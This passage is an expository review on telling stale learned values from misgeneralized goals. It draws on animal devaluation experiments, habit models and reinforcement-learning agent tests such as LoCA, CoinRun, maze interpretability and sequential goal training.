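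De Wit and colleagues ran five experiments, two of which closely followed the 2009 procedure. In each, they varied the amount of training and then devalued one outcome by disconnecting the device that delivered a shock, removing an earpiece, announcing that some coins now cost points, or letting participants eat as much of a snack as they liked.

| What participants worked for | Number of participants | Shorter training | Longer training |
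|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding a shock | 74 | 2 trials per signal | 33 trials per signal |
| Avoiding a loud noise | 72 | 4 trials per signal | 48 or 96 trials per signal |
| Coins worth points | 43 | 32 trials per signal | 160 trials per signal |
| M&Ms and corn chips | 64 | About 1,900 presses in one day | About 8,600 presses over three days |
| M&Ms and popcorn | 51 | About 2,100 presses in one day | About 11,400 presses over three days |

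None of the experiments showed that longer training produced stronger habits. In the shock experiment, participants reduced their responses by an average of 74% when the shock was no longer possible, but by only 2% when it still was. The noise experiment gave the most ambiguous result. The difference between its training groups fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.062), but the participants with the most training were no less sensitive to devaluation than those with the least. In the other three experiments, a statistical comparison moderately favoured extra training having no effect on sensitivity.

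The two snack experiments differed in small ways from the 2009 study. De Wit and colleagues reminded participants each day that they could stop pressing if they did not want any more food, which may have encouraged them to think about their goal. The 2009 participants did the task in a noisy brain scanner, where stress might have made habits stronger or harder to override.

More training might still have had an effect. De Wit and colleagues cite a diary study in which everyday habits took an average of 66 days to form, ranging from 18 to 254. Participants in all five experiments also made some responses for devalued outcomes, which is consistent with habit, but the researchers could not increase those responses through repetition. They concluded that no procedure available at the time could do so reliably in healthy people.

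Persistence in these tests therefore has at least two possible causes, a strong habit or weak goal-directed control. Some evidence from people with obsessive-compulsive disorder points to weak goal-directed control. In a study that de Wit and colleagues review, patients' failures to adjust were related to their knowledge of which action led to which outcome, not to their knowledge of which action went with which signal. Brain research can help separate the causes. In rats, damage to one part of the striatum disrupts habit formation, but the animals can still act on the outcomes they expect.

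### Habits without stored values

A strong habit may not involve an outdated value either. *Habits without Values* (Miller, Shenhav and Ludvig, 2019) presents a model in which repeating an action strengthens the tendency to take it again, whatever the result. The model's habit system links a situation directly to an action and stores no estimate of the reward the action will bring.

In a simple version of such a rule, the strength of a habit ranges from 0 to 1. Each time the rat presses the lever, the strength moves a tenth of the way towards 1, and each time the rat does something else in the same situation, it moves a tenth of the way towards 0. Starting from 0, ten presses in a row raise the strength to 0.65, and twenty raise it to 0.88. The calculation doesn't include reward, so if the food becomes worthless, another press still strengthens the habit. In temporal-difference learning,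 a press followed by a worthless pellet would lower the cached value.

Reward still matters indirectly, because it affects which actions the animal repeats. In Miller, Ludvig and colleagues' *Re-aligning models of habitual and goal-directed decision-making*, a goal-directed system learns the values of actions, and a separate habit system learns from every action the agent takes. The two systems together determine the agent's next action. In one simulation, action A produced a reward half the time and action B never did. After 1,000 trials, the researchers swapped these odds. The goal-directed system soon favoured B, but the habit system kept favouring A until the agent had been choosing B consistently for some time.

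The model reproduces the main findings from devaluation tests, including the effect of overtraining. It also accounts for the tendency of people and animals to repeat recent choices regardless of the outcome. Miller and colleagues also cite brain research, in which model-free and model-based learning appear to use largely overlapping circuits, mostly those involved in goal-directed behaviour. The circuits for habits are more clearly separate. One would expect this if both kinds of learning belonged to a goal-directed system and habits depended on something else.

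The argument leaves open the possibility that cached values sometimes cause persistence. An overtrained rat would keep pressing in extinction whether it relied on a cached value or on a habit that stores no value, so the standard test cannot distinguish between them. The distinction could still matter in practice. In The Brown Daily Herald's *study suggests habits formed by repetition not reward* (2019), Shenhav explains that relearning an outcome's value should be enough to change a habit if habits store values, but that otherwise a person has to relearn the behaviour itself.

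Researchers also disagree about how much habits depend on goals. *Habitual Behavior Is Goal-Driven* argues that habits respond to changes in a goal's value, but perhaps more slowly because people pay less attention to the consequences of routine actions. Wood, Mazar and Neal (2021) reply that familiar situations activate habitual responses regardless of a person's goals, although people can also use those responses to pursue a goal. On the first view, people might persist because they are slow to notice a change, and researchers using a short test could mistake that delay for a lasting inability to respond.

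Even an animal that chooses its actions entirely by planning could fail the test. Garrett et al. (2023) model such an animal, which sorts its experiences into groups according to the circumstances it believes apply. If it puts the illness in one group and lever-pressing in another, it may not apply what it learned from the illness when it returns to the lever. In their simulations, this failure appeared after overtraining, as habits do in the laboratory.

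### What the test leaves out

An animal that keeps pressing after the outcome is devalued has not used the outcome's new value to control the action. This does not establish that the animal stores an outdated value for the action. The test was also not designed to detect a misgeneralized goal, which becomes apparent in a new situation, because it changes the outcome's value while keeping the situation as similar as possible to training.

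The cheese maze shows why a devaluation test could mislead in such a case. Suppose the mouse has learned to value the upper right corner instead of the cheese, and can plan a route there. An experimenter makes the cheese worthless and returns the mouse to a maze with the cheese in its usual place. The mouse still goes to the corner, so the experimenter might conclude that it is acting out of habit or has an outdated value for the cheese. If the experimenter instead made the corner unpleasant, the mouse could change its plans immediately, and the experimenter would conclude that it is goal-directed.

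These predictions follow from the definitions, not from an experiment. The mouse has the same misgeneralized goal in both cases, but the result depends on which outcome the experimenter devalues. Experimenters could reasonably assume that the rats were pressing for food. With the mouse, they would first have to find out whether it was looking for the cheese or the corner, for instance by moving the cheese while it was still worth eating.

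## Which tests of behaviour separate the two in an artificial agent?

An experimenter has far more control over a computer program than over a rat. She can copy an agent, restore it to an earlier stage of training, switch off its learning during a test, and read the rule that calculates its reward. This lets her investigate a useless pursuit by comparing the payoff before and after a suspected change, placing the agent in unfamiliar situations, mapping where it makes mistakes, telling it that the payoff has changed, or blocking its usual route.

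Returning the agent to its original environment would not reveal the cause of its behaviour. An outdated value is correct again once the old payoff is back. Pursuing a misgeneralized goal earns about as much there as pursuing the intended goal, as it did throughout training. An agent that only repeats practised movements will succeed there too.

### Comparing payoffs before and after

The criterion of a changed payoff or a new situation leads to a procedure with three steps:

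1. Record the situations in which the agent pursues the useless end.
2. Search the training records for the same observations.
3. Check whether the same behaviour after those observations earned a different reward in training.

If the agent's current observations match those from training but the rewards differ, a stale value is the more likely explanation. If the reward rule is the same and training contained few observations like the current ones, a misgeneralized goal is more likely.

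The comparison can go wrong if the experimenter looks only at the reward for the action itself. In Monster Gridworld, picking up a shield gives a reward of 0 whether the monsters are dangerous or harmless. The rewards differ only later, when a monster hits an agent that has no shield. When an action is a means to an end, the experimenter therefore has to compare the rewards along the whole course of action.

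Exact matches may also be too rare to use. If no two things share a square, Monster Gridworld has about 1.5 × 10³⁰ possible starting boards, and an agent that trains for three billion steps sees at most three billion boards. Almost no test board will exactly match a training board, so the experimenter has to decide which features to match. The presence of monsters is a sensible choice because it determines whether a shield is useful. If she matched boards by their number of apples instead, she would mistake boards without monsters for familiar ones.

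### Trying unfamiliar situations under the old payoff

This test uses a copy of the agent from before any payoff changed. The experimenter switches off its learning, keeps the original reward rule and places it in situations where the end does not serve its purpose. An agent with a misgeneralized goal should already pursue the end there. An agent whose only problem is a value that later became outdated should behave correctly. If nobody has trained the agent since the change, its weights are the same as before, so the experimenter can test the current agent instead.

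The experiments by Langosco and colleagues with coins, cheese and surplus keys are tests of this kind, because the reward rule stayed the same while the situations changed. Shah and colleagues repeated the CoinRun experiment, again using an invisible coin as a control. Over 1,000 episodes, an agent trained only with the coin at the end of the level earned nearly the same reward whether or not it could see the coin, so it was collecting most of its coins by accident.

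An agent can also fail because the unfamiliar situation is harder. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* addresses this by changing a grid world in ways that keep the task equally difficult. The agent coped well with these changes but did worse on harder grids, and irrelevant objects that resembled goals affected its behaviour. An experimenter who had tested only larger or more cluttered grids could have mistaken a lack of skill for a different goal.

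Passing this test shows only that the agent behaves correctly in the situations the experimenter tried. An agent that ignores shields on boards without monsters may still have learned a proxy that involves a feature nobody varied. Failure establishes that something was wrong before the payoff changed, but the agent may also have acquired a stale value since then.

### Mapping the errors

An agent that keeps learning after a payoff changes will correct its estimates in the places it visits, so an outdated value should last longest where the agent has not returned since the change. Errors from a misgeneralized goal should instead appear wherever the proxy is present without the reward. To tell these patterns apart, the experimenter can test the agent in many situations and record whether it has been back to each one since the change and how closely each one resembles the proxy.

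Suppose the monsters become harmless while the agent is still learning, but for a while it meets only boards with one monster. By definition, a stale preference for shields should fade first on those boards and last longer on boards with five monsters. This difference may be blurred, because a neural network uses the same weights for every board and some of the correction will spread to the five-monster boards.

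Continued learning can also correct a misgeneralized goal where the agent often meets the problem, so a late map may show fewer errors under either explanation. An earlier map helps because a stale value causes errors in situations the agent used to handle correctly, while a misgeneralized goal causes errors in situations it may never have handled correctly. If learning has been off since the change, a stale value should cause errors wherever the payoff changed, because the agent has not updated any of its estimates.

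Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, mapped the errors of one of the cheese-seeking agents trained by Langosco and colleagues. During training, the cheese was always in the 5-by-5 region at the upper right. Mini and colleagues placed it anywhere in the maze and analysed 5,239 runs in which the agent had to choose between a path to the cheese and a path to the corner. The agent reached the cheese in about 71% of these runs, so a test in a single maze could have suggested either goal.

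Mini and colleagues used three distances to predict whether the agent would reach the cheese: the straight-line distance from the cheese to the corner, and the straight-line and walking distances from the cheese to the square where the paths separated. Their predictions were 82.4% accurate, compared with 71.4% for always predicting that it would. The straight-line distance to that square still helped to predict the choice after they had accounted for the walking distance. They conclude that seeing the cheese nearby triggers the agent's pursuit of it.

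These errors depended on features of the maze, as expected from a misgeneralized goal. But the payoff never changed, so the experiment does not show what pattern of errors an outdated value would produce.

### Giving the agent news of a changed payoff

The devaluation test, in which an outcome loses its value away from the task, has a direct counterpart for artificial agents. An experimenter has to withhold the outcome from a rat during the final check so that the rat can't learn from it, but she can switch off a program's learning instead. If the agent has a memory, she should still hide the rewards, because it could respond to them within an episode even with learning off.

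As in the animal experiments, a planner should change course as soon as it can use the news that an outcome has lost its value, while an agent with cached action values should continue as before. An agent with a misgeneralized goal should also continue if the news concerns only the intended goal. If the agent changes course promptly, this suggests that it was pursuing the devalued outcome and lacked up-to-date information about it. Persistence is harder to interpret because the agent may have a cached value, a different goal, or no ability to use the news.

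van Seijen, Nekoei and colleagues (2020), in *The LoCA Regret*, developed a test of this kind, called Local Change Adaptation. The environment has two places that give rewards, T1 and T2, at opposite ends. The test has three phases:

1. The agent trains throughout the environment. Reaching T1 earns 4 and reaching T2 earns 2.
2. The reward at T1 falls to 1, without any announcement. The agent now always starts close to T1, in an area it cannot leave, so it can learn about the new reward but cannot practise going anywhere else.
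3. The agent trains throughout the environment again. At regular intervals, the researchers pause its learning, start it about halfway between the two places and check whether it goes to T2.

The change affects only one reward, but it reverses the best route from most of the environment. The first experiment used a grid of 25 by 4 squares and a discount factor of 0.97. Doubling the reward justifies up to 22 extra steps, because 0.97²² is 0.51 and 0.97²³ is slightly less than 0.50. An agent halfway between the two places should therefore head for T1 before the change and for T2 after it.

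van Seijen and colleagues scored each agent by its "regret". At each check, they took the proportion of test runs that failed to reach T2 in time and multiplied it by the number of training steps between checks. They then added up the results. An agent that uses the news from the start scores 0. The averages over ten runs, in thousands of training steps, were as follows.

| Agent | How it uses what it has learned | Regret |
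|---|---|---|
| Full planner | Recalculates values throughout the grid from its model | 0.00 |
| Full planner with a tenth of the learning rate | The same | 0.00 |
| Limited planner | Uses its model to update only the current square's value | 1.72 |
| Sarsa | Model-free | 14.92 |
| Q-learning | Model-free | 39.52 |

The slow planner still scored 0 because the first two phases lasted until each agent had finished learning. This distinguishes an agent that learns slowly from one that cannot apply what it has learned elsewhere. The limited planner had an accurate model too, but its values for distant squares stayed out of date until it visited them.

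The researchers also tested MuZero, a program that plans with a learned model, on a version of Mountain Car, a standard task in which an underpowered car has to climb a hill. MuZero's regret ranged from 2.24 to 6.12, depending on its settings, compared with 7.30 for Sarsa, a model-free agent. MuZero adapted faster than Sarsa but did not match an ideal planner.

One possible reason is that a model's predictions can depend on the agent's old behaviour. Predicting the result of one action requires no assumption about later actions, but predicting five steps ahead does. In the grid, agents that planned with one-step, two-step and five-step models had regrets of 1.68, 24.87 and 34.77, respectively. The longer predictions were based on the agent acting as it had in training, so an agent can plan with such a model and still pursue its old goal.

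#### Why agents with a model can still fail

Wan, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods*, simplified the test by checking whether an agent comes close to the best possible return while it is still confined near T1. They compared three planners on a grid where a quarter of the moves went in a random direction. All three did about equally well in the first phase, but only one adapted in the second. The other two mostly moved back andforth, earning nothing. Sarsa did better than those two because it kept going to T1, which still gave a reward of 1. A low score after the change therefore can't show on its own that an agent is pursuing an outdated end, so the experimenter also has to record where the agent goes.

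Wan and colleagues then tested two deep-learning agents, PlaNet and DreamerV2, which had to use images to guide a simulated two-jointed arm to a target. Neither adapted to the change in reward. Both agents learn by repeatedly drawing examples from a replay buffer, a store of past experience. The researchers ran one version of the experiment in which the buffer kept everything, and another in which they emptied it when the reward changed and refilled it with experience from random movements.

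Maps of the rewards that DreamerV2 predicted show a different problem in each version. With the full buffer, it still overestimated the reward at T1 after training there, because old examples with a reward of 4 remained among the new ones. The version with the emptied buffer learned the correct reward at T1 but lost its accurate predictions for the rest of the environment. This is an example of catastrophic forgetting, in which learning about one thing overwrites what a neural network has learned about another.

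These results make the error map harder to interpret, because an experimenter who looks only at where the errors occur could mistake forgetting for an outdated value. With the full buffer, the agent kept an outdated estimate for the place it had been revisiting. With the emptied buffer, it made errors about places it had not revisited, although their rewards had not changed. Comparing each wrong estimate with the old reward reduces the risk of confusion. An outdated estimate should still reflect the old reward, while an estimate damaged by forgetting need not match any reward that ever applied.

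Alver, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and Precup (2024) tackled both problems in *Partial Models for Building Adaptive Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Agents* by giving an agent separate models and stores of experience for different parts of its environment. When the agent detects an unusual reward in one part, it clears the old examples for that part only, retrains that part's model and uses all its models to update its values. They report that versions of PlaNet and Dreamer with this design adapted to the changed reward. The failures in the earlier experiment were therefore due in good part to how the agents stored and updated experience.

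Goal misgeneralization is an unlikely explanation for those failures. The agents had trained throughout the environment before the change, so the later checks did not put them in new situations. *Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes* (2023) describes the tested ability as applying new information to places the agent has not recently visited. An agent that fails lacks this ability in the tested conditions, but its original goal may have been correct.

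#### Telling an agent in words

If an agent understands language, an experimenter can also tell it that an outcome is no longer rewarded. *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (2026) describes a devaluation experiment for language-model agents. After an agent has learned from the consequences of its actions, the experimenter either sets the reward for an outcome to zero in a separate phase, without comment, or tells the agent that the outcome is now worthless.

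The two methods can give different results. A message is a new observation, and an agent that ignores it may never have learned to use such messages. An agent that generally follows instructions may stop pursuing the outcome when told to, whatever caused it to persist earlier. The silent method avoids these problems but depends on the agent noticing the lower reward and connecting it with its earlier actions. The agent that followed the wrong partner between coloured spheres could observe its penalties and still did not change its behaviour. The paper also cautions that an agent can solve a simple devaluation task in many ways, so its behaviour reveals little about which one it uses.

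### Blocking the usual route

In the last test, the experimenter closes the agent's usual route and leaves a longer one open. An agent that has cached a sequence of actions should keep trying the old movements or get stuck, while one that pursues an end should find the longer route, if it has the skill and can perceive the barrier.

The test can therefore distinguish a cached action from a pursued end, but not a stale end from a misgeneralized one. An agent can find a detour to an end whether or not that end was once worth reaching. A mouse that had learned to seek the corner would take a detour there, just as the agent with the outdated value would take one to the emptied chest.

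A successful detour does not prove that an agent plans ahead. Langosco and colleagues trained their maze agents on many different layouts, using networks that turned each image into an action without explicitly searching through future moves. Such a network can learn to react to arrangements of walls it has never seen. The detour shows that the agent's behaviour is more flexible than a fixed sequence of movements, but that flexibility may come from varied training.

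Repeated attempts are weaker evidence of a goal than a detour is. In a task from *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025), an agent builds a tower from 15 blocks, and the tower falls when it reaches a certain height. The agent can give up or start again, and the paper treats starting again as a sign of goal-directedness. Another task counts how many times an agent measures a height, with each measurement adding less information than the last. The paper notes that a language model can get stuck repeating the same output, so the count does not distinguish deliberate persistence from habit. Counting how often an agent walks into a blocked passage would have the same problem.

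### The five tests on Monster Gridworld

Monster Gridworld provides a clear case of each explanation. The 25-step agent's preference for shields in the original game is misgeneralized, while the 200-step agent's preference for them in the hypothetical version with harmless monsters is outdated.

Two of the tests need adjustment. The agents cannot read a message, so the experimenter would have to show them that collisions have become harmless. She could let a copy of the 200-step agent learn on boards with harmless monsters but no shields, then switch off its learning and return it to ordinary boards. The original game has no changed payoff to reveal, so the 25-step agent would serve as a comparison. A copy of it could spend as long on boards with neither monsters nor shields.

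Blocking the route is harder to test because the agents probably could not see an added wall. They observe the board as four layers of 14 by 14 squares, which is just enough for one layer each for the agent, monsters, shields and apples. An agent that bumped into the wall might seem to be repeating a habit when it could not see the obstacle. A fair test would require agents that had learned to recognise walls.

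The table gives the expected results. Shah and colleagues measured two of them, and the rest are derived from the definitions and the rules of the two games.

| Test | 25-step agent, original rule | 200-step agent, harmless monsters | Do the results differ? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare payoffs | Derived: the rule is the same, but boards without monsters were rare in training | Derived: the boards are familiar, but a collision without a shield gives 0 instead of −1 | Yes |
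| Try boards without monsters under the old rule | Measured: the agent collects surplus shields | Measured: the agent collects shields at roughly the random rate | Yes |
| Map the errors | Derived: the surplus appears on boards without monsters | Derived: the surplus appears on boards with monsters | Yes |
| Show the change away from the task | Derived: there is no change to show, and the surplus continues | Derived: the surplus largely continues, because the agent has no model with which to use the news | No |
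| Block the usual route | Derived: the agent finds another way to the shields, if it can see the barrier | Derived: the same | No |

The expected effect of showing an agent the change depends on the kind of agent. Shah and colleagues trained theirs with a method that adjusts the policy directly and does not build a model for planning. A planner with an outdated estimate of the penalty for collisions should stop collecting the useless shields after learning on the separate boards, which would distinguish it from the 25-step agent. Even in an agent that doesn't plan, training on boards with no shields could accidentally change how the network responds to shields, as happened to DreamerV2's predictions for places it no longer visited.

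To compare payoffs or map errors, the experimenter must know what the agent should do on each board. In a game, she can calculate this from the rules. On a board full of monsters, for example, she can count collecting shields as an error only if she knows that the monsters have become harmless. For the test under the old rule, she needs to know only the payoff that applied in training.

### Looking inside the agent

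Evidence from inside a network can help to identify what the agent is pursuing, which an experimenter needs to know before she can choose an outcome to devalue. Mini and colleagues visually inspected the 128 channels about halfway through the maze network. Each channel is a 16-by-16 grid of numbers that corresponds roughly to a map of the maze. In 11 of them, high numbers marked the position of the cheese.

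They then tested whether these channels affected the agent's choices by replacing their contents with those from another maze. The agent's preferred move at the decision point changed in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different position in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same position. The channels therefore influence behaviour mainly through the position of the cheese, although they also carry some other information.

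When the researchers raised just one of the 32,768 numbers at that stage of the network to 5.5, the agent often went to the corresponding part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. This worked less well for places far from the usual path to the corner. Editing all 11 channels was slightly more effective, and moving the real cheese was more effective still, which suggests that other parts of the network also track the cheese's location.

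In another experiment, researchers calculated how the network's activity differed with and without cheese in a maze, then subtracted that difference while the agent was choosing its moves. The agent became much less likely to head for the cheese. Adding the difference did not have the opposite effect. Adding a similar difference for the corner made the agent more likely to go there, but subtracting it did not make the agent less likely to do so.

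These experiments show that the agent could detect the cheese and use its position, even though it often went to the corner. That supports goal misgeneralization over a simple failure to recognise the cheese. But the experiments do not distinguish a misgeneralized goal from a stale value, because an agent that had correctly learned to seek cheese would also need to track it, and would presumably keep tracking it after the cheese became worthless. A high value estimate would not distinguish the two either, as the critic in CoinRun showed. An experimenter could learn more by using copies of the agent saved at different times to check whether an estimate that is wrong now was right for the same situation under the old payoff.

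Researchers have since applied related methods to language models. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* used probes, simple models trained to read information from a network's internal activity, to look for information about the goal before and after the agent reasoned about its next move. In *Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models*, Qin, Cohen and Reddy (2026) found that models with more than about ten billion parameters could infer unstated relationships, mostly by storing links between pairs of things and combining them when needed. They also altered a small set of internal signals, which gave the models "false memories" and changed their behaviour predictably.

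Their tasks concerned relationships between things, not the value of goals, but a similar intervention might help with devaluation. If an experimenter could change only the stored link between an action and its outcome, or between an outcome and its worth, she could see which change stopped the pursuit. That would show which stored information the behaviour depends on, but she would still need the training history to establish whether that information had ever been correct.

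## What does further training reveal about the cause?

An experimenter can also switch an agent's learning back on and let it learn that the old end no longer brings reward. The pursuit will usually fade. As with the tree-chopping agent, that alone is weak evidence about the cause, because new rewards can both correct an outdated estimate and supply exceptions that the original training lacked.

Agents that differ greatly can reach the same good final result. In the grid experiment by Wan and colleagues, even the two planners that had failed to adapt near the changed reward reached the best policy once training resumed throughout the grid. An experimenter learns more from how the pursuit fades, how far a correction spreads, whether the pursuit comes back, and whether a new agent would acquire it too than from the final result.

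### How fast the pursuit fades

The speed of recovery during further training mainly helps identify a lack of skill. Shah and colleagues' definition of goal misgeneralization implies that an agent with a misgeneralized goal will recover quickly. An agent with a stale value should also recover quickly, since it keeps its other skills and only has to revise what one thing is worth. If retraining takes as long as training a new agent, the old one probably never had the skill.

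A slow recovery can have other causes, such as a low learning rate. Wan and colleagues criticise the original version of the Local Change Adaptation test for measuring how much further training an agent needed after failing to adapt. Better exploration or more reusable internal features can shorten that training, whether or not the agent plans.

The start of the recovery curve may be more useful than its slope for identifying the cause. By definition, if the payoff changed, the agent's reward should drop from a good level before it climbs, whereas if the goal misgeneralized, the reward should be low from the agent's first encounter with the new situations. An experimenter can check this only with records from before retraining began.

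### Correcting the agent in one place

An experimenter can retrain an agent in only one place, as in the Local Change Adaptation test. If the correction spreads elsewhere, that suggests the agent plans, whereas a correction that stays local suggests it stores values separately.

A local correction could also come from a misgeneralized goal. Suppose we retrain the cheese-seeking mouse on a few mazes with the cheese in the lower left corner. It might learn to look for cheese, or it might just add the lower left corner to the places it visits. We could distinguish the two only by testing it with the cheese somewhere else.

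As a check, Wan and colleagues keep a final phase in which the agent trains across the whole environment. If an agent still does badly after a long time in this phase, it may be unable to learn the new task from any experience, or its designers may have let its exploration or learning rate shrink over time because they assumed nothing would change. In either case, its earlier failure to spread the correction is weak evidence about how it stores values.

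### Training a new agent for comparison

In a fresh-agent control, the experimenter trains a new agent only under the later conditions and compares it with the agent that also trained under the earlier ones. If the new agent also learns to pursue the useless end, the later conditions are enough to produce that behavior. If it doesn't, the earlier training must have contributed.

In the hypothetical game with harmless monsters, a new agent never loses a point in a collision, so it has no reason to collect shields. Any surplus shields that the older agent still collects must therefore result from its earlier training. In the original game, a new agent trained on 25-step episodes should again collect surplus shields, because short episodes produce that surplus even without an earlier payoff.

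The comparison needs several new agents, because two copies can learn different goals by chance. The older agent has also had more training in total, so the experimenter should train some of the new agents for the same total time.

### Two goals in sequence

*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, by Jason Ross Brown and Edward James Young, includes this comparison for many pairs of goals. Brown and Young trained agents in randomly generated 8-by-8 mazes, each with one goal object, such as a red cross. Reaching the object gave a reward of 1, and every other step gave a reward of −0.1. An episode ended when the agent reached the object or after 200 steps.

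The goals were twelve objects, in three colours and four shapes. One agent trained on each object for 3 million steps. Copies of each agent then trained for another 3 million steps, each on one of eight red or black goals. This gave 12 agents with one stage of training and 96 with two. Further agents, whose training mazes also held a worthless distractor object, brought the total to 298.

Brown and Young then placed each agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which it reached first. They used 24 objects, whose features included a colour and two shapes that had never belonged to a goal, and ran 100 episodes for each of the 276 possible pairs.

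To check whether these choices were coherent, Brown and Young gave each object a score s for each agent, and assumed that the probability of choosing object A over object B depends only on the difference:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B))

They fitted the scores to three quarters of an agent's pairs and used them to predict the rest. Excluding pairs in which the two objects' shares differed by less than 10 percentage points, the scores correctly predicted the favoured object 89.73% of the time. A preference that survives later training is therefore unlikely to be just noise.

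Early preferences survived further training. An agent that trained on blue diamonds and then on red crosses still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds, and it valued crosses too. An agent that trained only on red crosses lacked the preference for blue objects and diamonds. Brown and Young checked this pattern across all the two-stage agents without distractors by comparing agents whose first goal had a certain colour or shape with agents whose training differed only in that feature. The feature scored much higher if it had been part of the first goal, even though it was absent from the second.

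When the two goals shared a feature, the earlier training also affected what the agent learned about the new goal. After training on red diamonds and then red crosses, an agent valued red more strongly than before. But it valued crosses far less than an agent trained only on red crosses did.

The agents' reward during training would not have revealed any of this. It often dropped when the goal changed and then recovered quickly. Sometimes it did not drop at all, because the new goal had a feature that the agent already pursued. So an agent can earn full reward in its current training while still strongly preferring something else.

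### Why the first goal survives

Brown and Young explain these results with a model that replaces each agent's 4.8 million parameters with ten numbers, w. The value of an object is

v = φ · Sw

where φ lists the object's features. The saliency matrix, S, describes how readily agents learn each feature and how learning about one affects another. If S is the identity matrix, all features are equally easy to learn and don't affect each other, and an object's value is the weight of its colour plus the weight of its shape. In a maze with one object, the model agent goes to it with probability p = 1 / (1 + e^−v).

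Training gradually changes the weights to increase

J = p + τh(p)

Here h(p) is the entropy, which is largest when p is one half, and τ sets how strongly this term holds the agent back from certainty. The weights move in the direction

∇J = (1 − τv) p(1 − p) Sᵀφ

With the identity matrix, Sᵀφ is φ, which is 1 for the goal's colour and shape and 0 for every other feature. Training on red crosses therefore changes the weights for red and cross but not those for blue and diamond. Learning stops when the goal's value, v, equals 1/τ. Brown and Young's fitted value for τ is 0.698, so v settles at about 1.43, and the agent goes to the goal about 81% of the time.

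Suppose a model agent's weights all start at 0 and it trains on blue diamonds. The weights for blue and diamond rise to about 0.72 each, for a total of 1.43. The agent then trains on red crosses. The weights for red and cross also rise to about 0.72 each, while the old weights don't change. The blue diamond is still worth 1.43, the same as the red cross, so the agent is equally likely to choose either.

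If the agent trains on red diamonds instead, red and diamond reach 0.72 each. When it moves on to red crosses, the new goal is already worth 0.72 because it is red. Red and cross split the remaining 0.72, so each gains 0.36.

| Training | Red | Cross | Blue | Diamond | Value of the old goal | Value of the current goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0 | 0 | none | 1.43 |
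| Blue diamond, then red cross | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 1.43 | 1.43 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.07 | 0.36 | 0 | 0.72 | 1.79 | 1.43 |

In the last row, the old goal is worth more than the current one because training on red crosses has made red more valuable, and red diamonds are also red.

The table's numbers come from the simplified model, not from Brown and Young's measurements. Their fitted matrix makes crosses the easiest feature to learn, and the fitted weights start slightly below zero. When the same equations use these fitted figures, an agent trained on blue diamonds and then on red crosses still values a blue diamond at 1.17, compared with −1.80 for an agent trained only on red crosses. In a maze with only a blue diamond, the first model agent would go to it about 76% of the time and the second about 14%.

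The result changes if the old object is still around but earns nothing. The weights then move in proportion to

(1 − p_new) Sᵀφ_new − p_old Sᵀφ_old

where p_new and p_old are the probabilities of going to the new goal and the old one. The second term lowers the old object's value, and does so faster the more often the agent goes to it. This downward push ends when the agent chooses the new goal about 81% of the time. In the simplified example with blue diamonds and red crosses, the blue diamond's value falls from 1.43 to about 0.03, close to where it was before any training. The agent would still go to it about 10% of the time when both objects were present.

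The reliability of these calculations depends on how well the model fits. Brown and Young fitted it only to agents with one stage of training, and it then predicted the preferences of two-stage agents with an average error of 0.185, compared with 0.378 for random guessing. A version based on only the latest goal had an error of 0.264, which is strong evidence that earlier goals matter. But on the full data, a version that left out the order of the goals did almost as well as the main model, with an error of 0.1534 compared with 0.1513. The experiment was also limited to one learning algorithm, one kind of network and two training stages, with a single random seed for each agent.

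### Outdated, misgeneralized or both?

The agent's continued preference for blue diamonds partly fits each explanation. Blue diamonds once earned a reward of 1. When the designers switched to red crosses, the agent stopped encountering blue diamonds, so nothing updated the value of the blue diamond itself, which is now outdated.

An agent that learned to seek blue diamonds may also favour green diamonds or blue rings, though it was never rewarded for reaching either. Those preferences were never right, so they are misgeneralizations, and updating the value of blue diamonds would not necessarily remove them.

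Training on red crosses also did not penalize agents for keeping the old goal of seeking blue diamonds. Each maze contained only one object, so an agent that sought both objects would have earned the same reward as one that sought only red crosses. Agents trained only on red crosses faced the same ambiguity but did not come to prefer blue diamonds, so the preference must have come from the earlier training, though the ambiguity could have preserved it.

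Both causes therefore seem to have contributed. Whether the result is a fault depends on what the designers wanted. It is not one if they wanted the agent to learn a second goal without losing the first.

### Suppressed or erased?

When training does discourage an old behaviour, the behaviour can disappear while much of what supported it remains in the network. Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured the behaviour and its underlying support separately in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*. They trained small transformers, the type of network used in language models, on sequences from an artificial grammar. In the main experiment, the grammar had four levels of rules and six ways to expand each symbol. They then fine-tuned the transformers, which meant training them further on sequences that used only three of the six.

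At first, about half of the rules in the networks' output came from the deleted set, but that share quickly fell to almost zero. When a deleted rule appeared in the input, the networks still predicted the continuation correctly. Their internal representations of deleted rules also stayed almost the same as those of the equivalent rules that remained. The predictions and representations began to decay only after orders of magnitude more training.

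Luo and colleagues traced the difference to two kinds of movement in the network's parameters. Their training method changes each parameter by roughly the learning rate, η, at every step. If the changes keep pointing the same way, a parameter moves a distance of about ηt in t steps. If their direction is random, it moves only about η√t. The number of steps needed to cover a given distance is therefore proportional to 1/η in the first case and 1/η² in the second. Suppression followed the 1/η pattern, and the loss of representations followed the 1/η² pattern. Tripling the learning rate would make suppression three times faster and the loss of representations nine times faster.

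In another test, they stopped penalising outputs that the network had already made very unlikely. The deleted rules stopped becoming rarer, but the representations decayed on the same schedule as before. Random drift was causing this decay, and continuing to discourage the old behaviour made no difference to it.

They also restored the full grammar at different points and timed how long the networks took to relearn the deleted rules. When the rules had been suppressed but their representations had not yet decayed, the networks relearned the upper three levels much faster than a new network learned them. Once the representations were gone, they relearned only the top level faster than a new network and took longer on the others. The lowest level always took longer, because a new network learns it almost immediately, while the fine-tuned one first has to undo the suppression.

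The relearning time began to rise while the representations were still intact, so a behaviour that returns slowly may have been suppressed more deeply rather than erased. A return much faster than learning from scratch is better evidence that something survived than a slow return is of erasure.

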